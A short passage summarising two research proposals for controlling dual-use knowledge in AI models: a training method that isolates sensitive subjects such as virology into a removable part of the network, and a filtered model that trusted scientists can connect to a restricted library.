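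Roland and colleagues propose a training method that steers what the model learns about each sensitive subject into a separate part of the network, which the developer can later delete or leave in place. One training run could produce a model with virology knowledge for vetted laboratories and one without it for the public. Anthropic, which worked on the project, says in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it has not used the method in any Claude model and may never do so. It also warns that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

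O'Brien and colleagues suggest a simpler arrangement, in which a company would train one model without hazardous biology and let trusted scientists connect it to a restricted library. This would work because a filtered model can still use documents it is given, which is otherwise a weakness of filtering.
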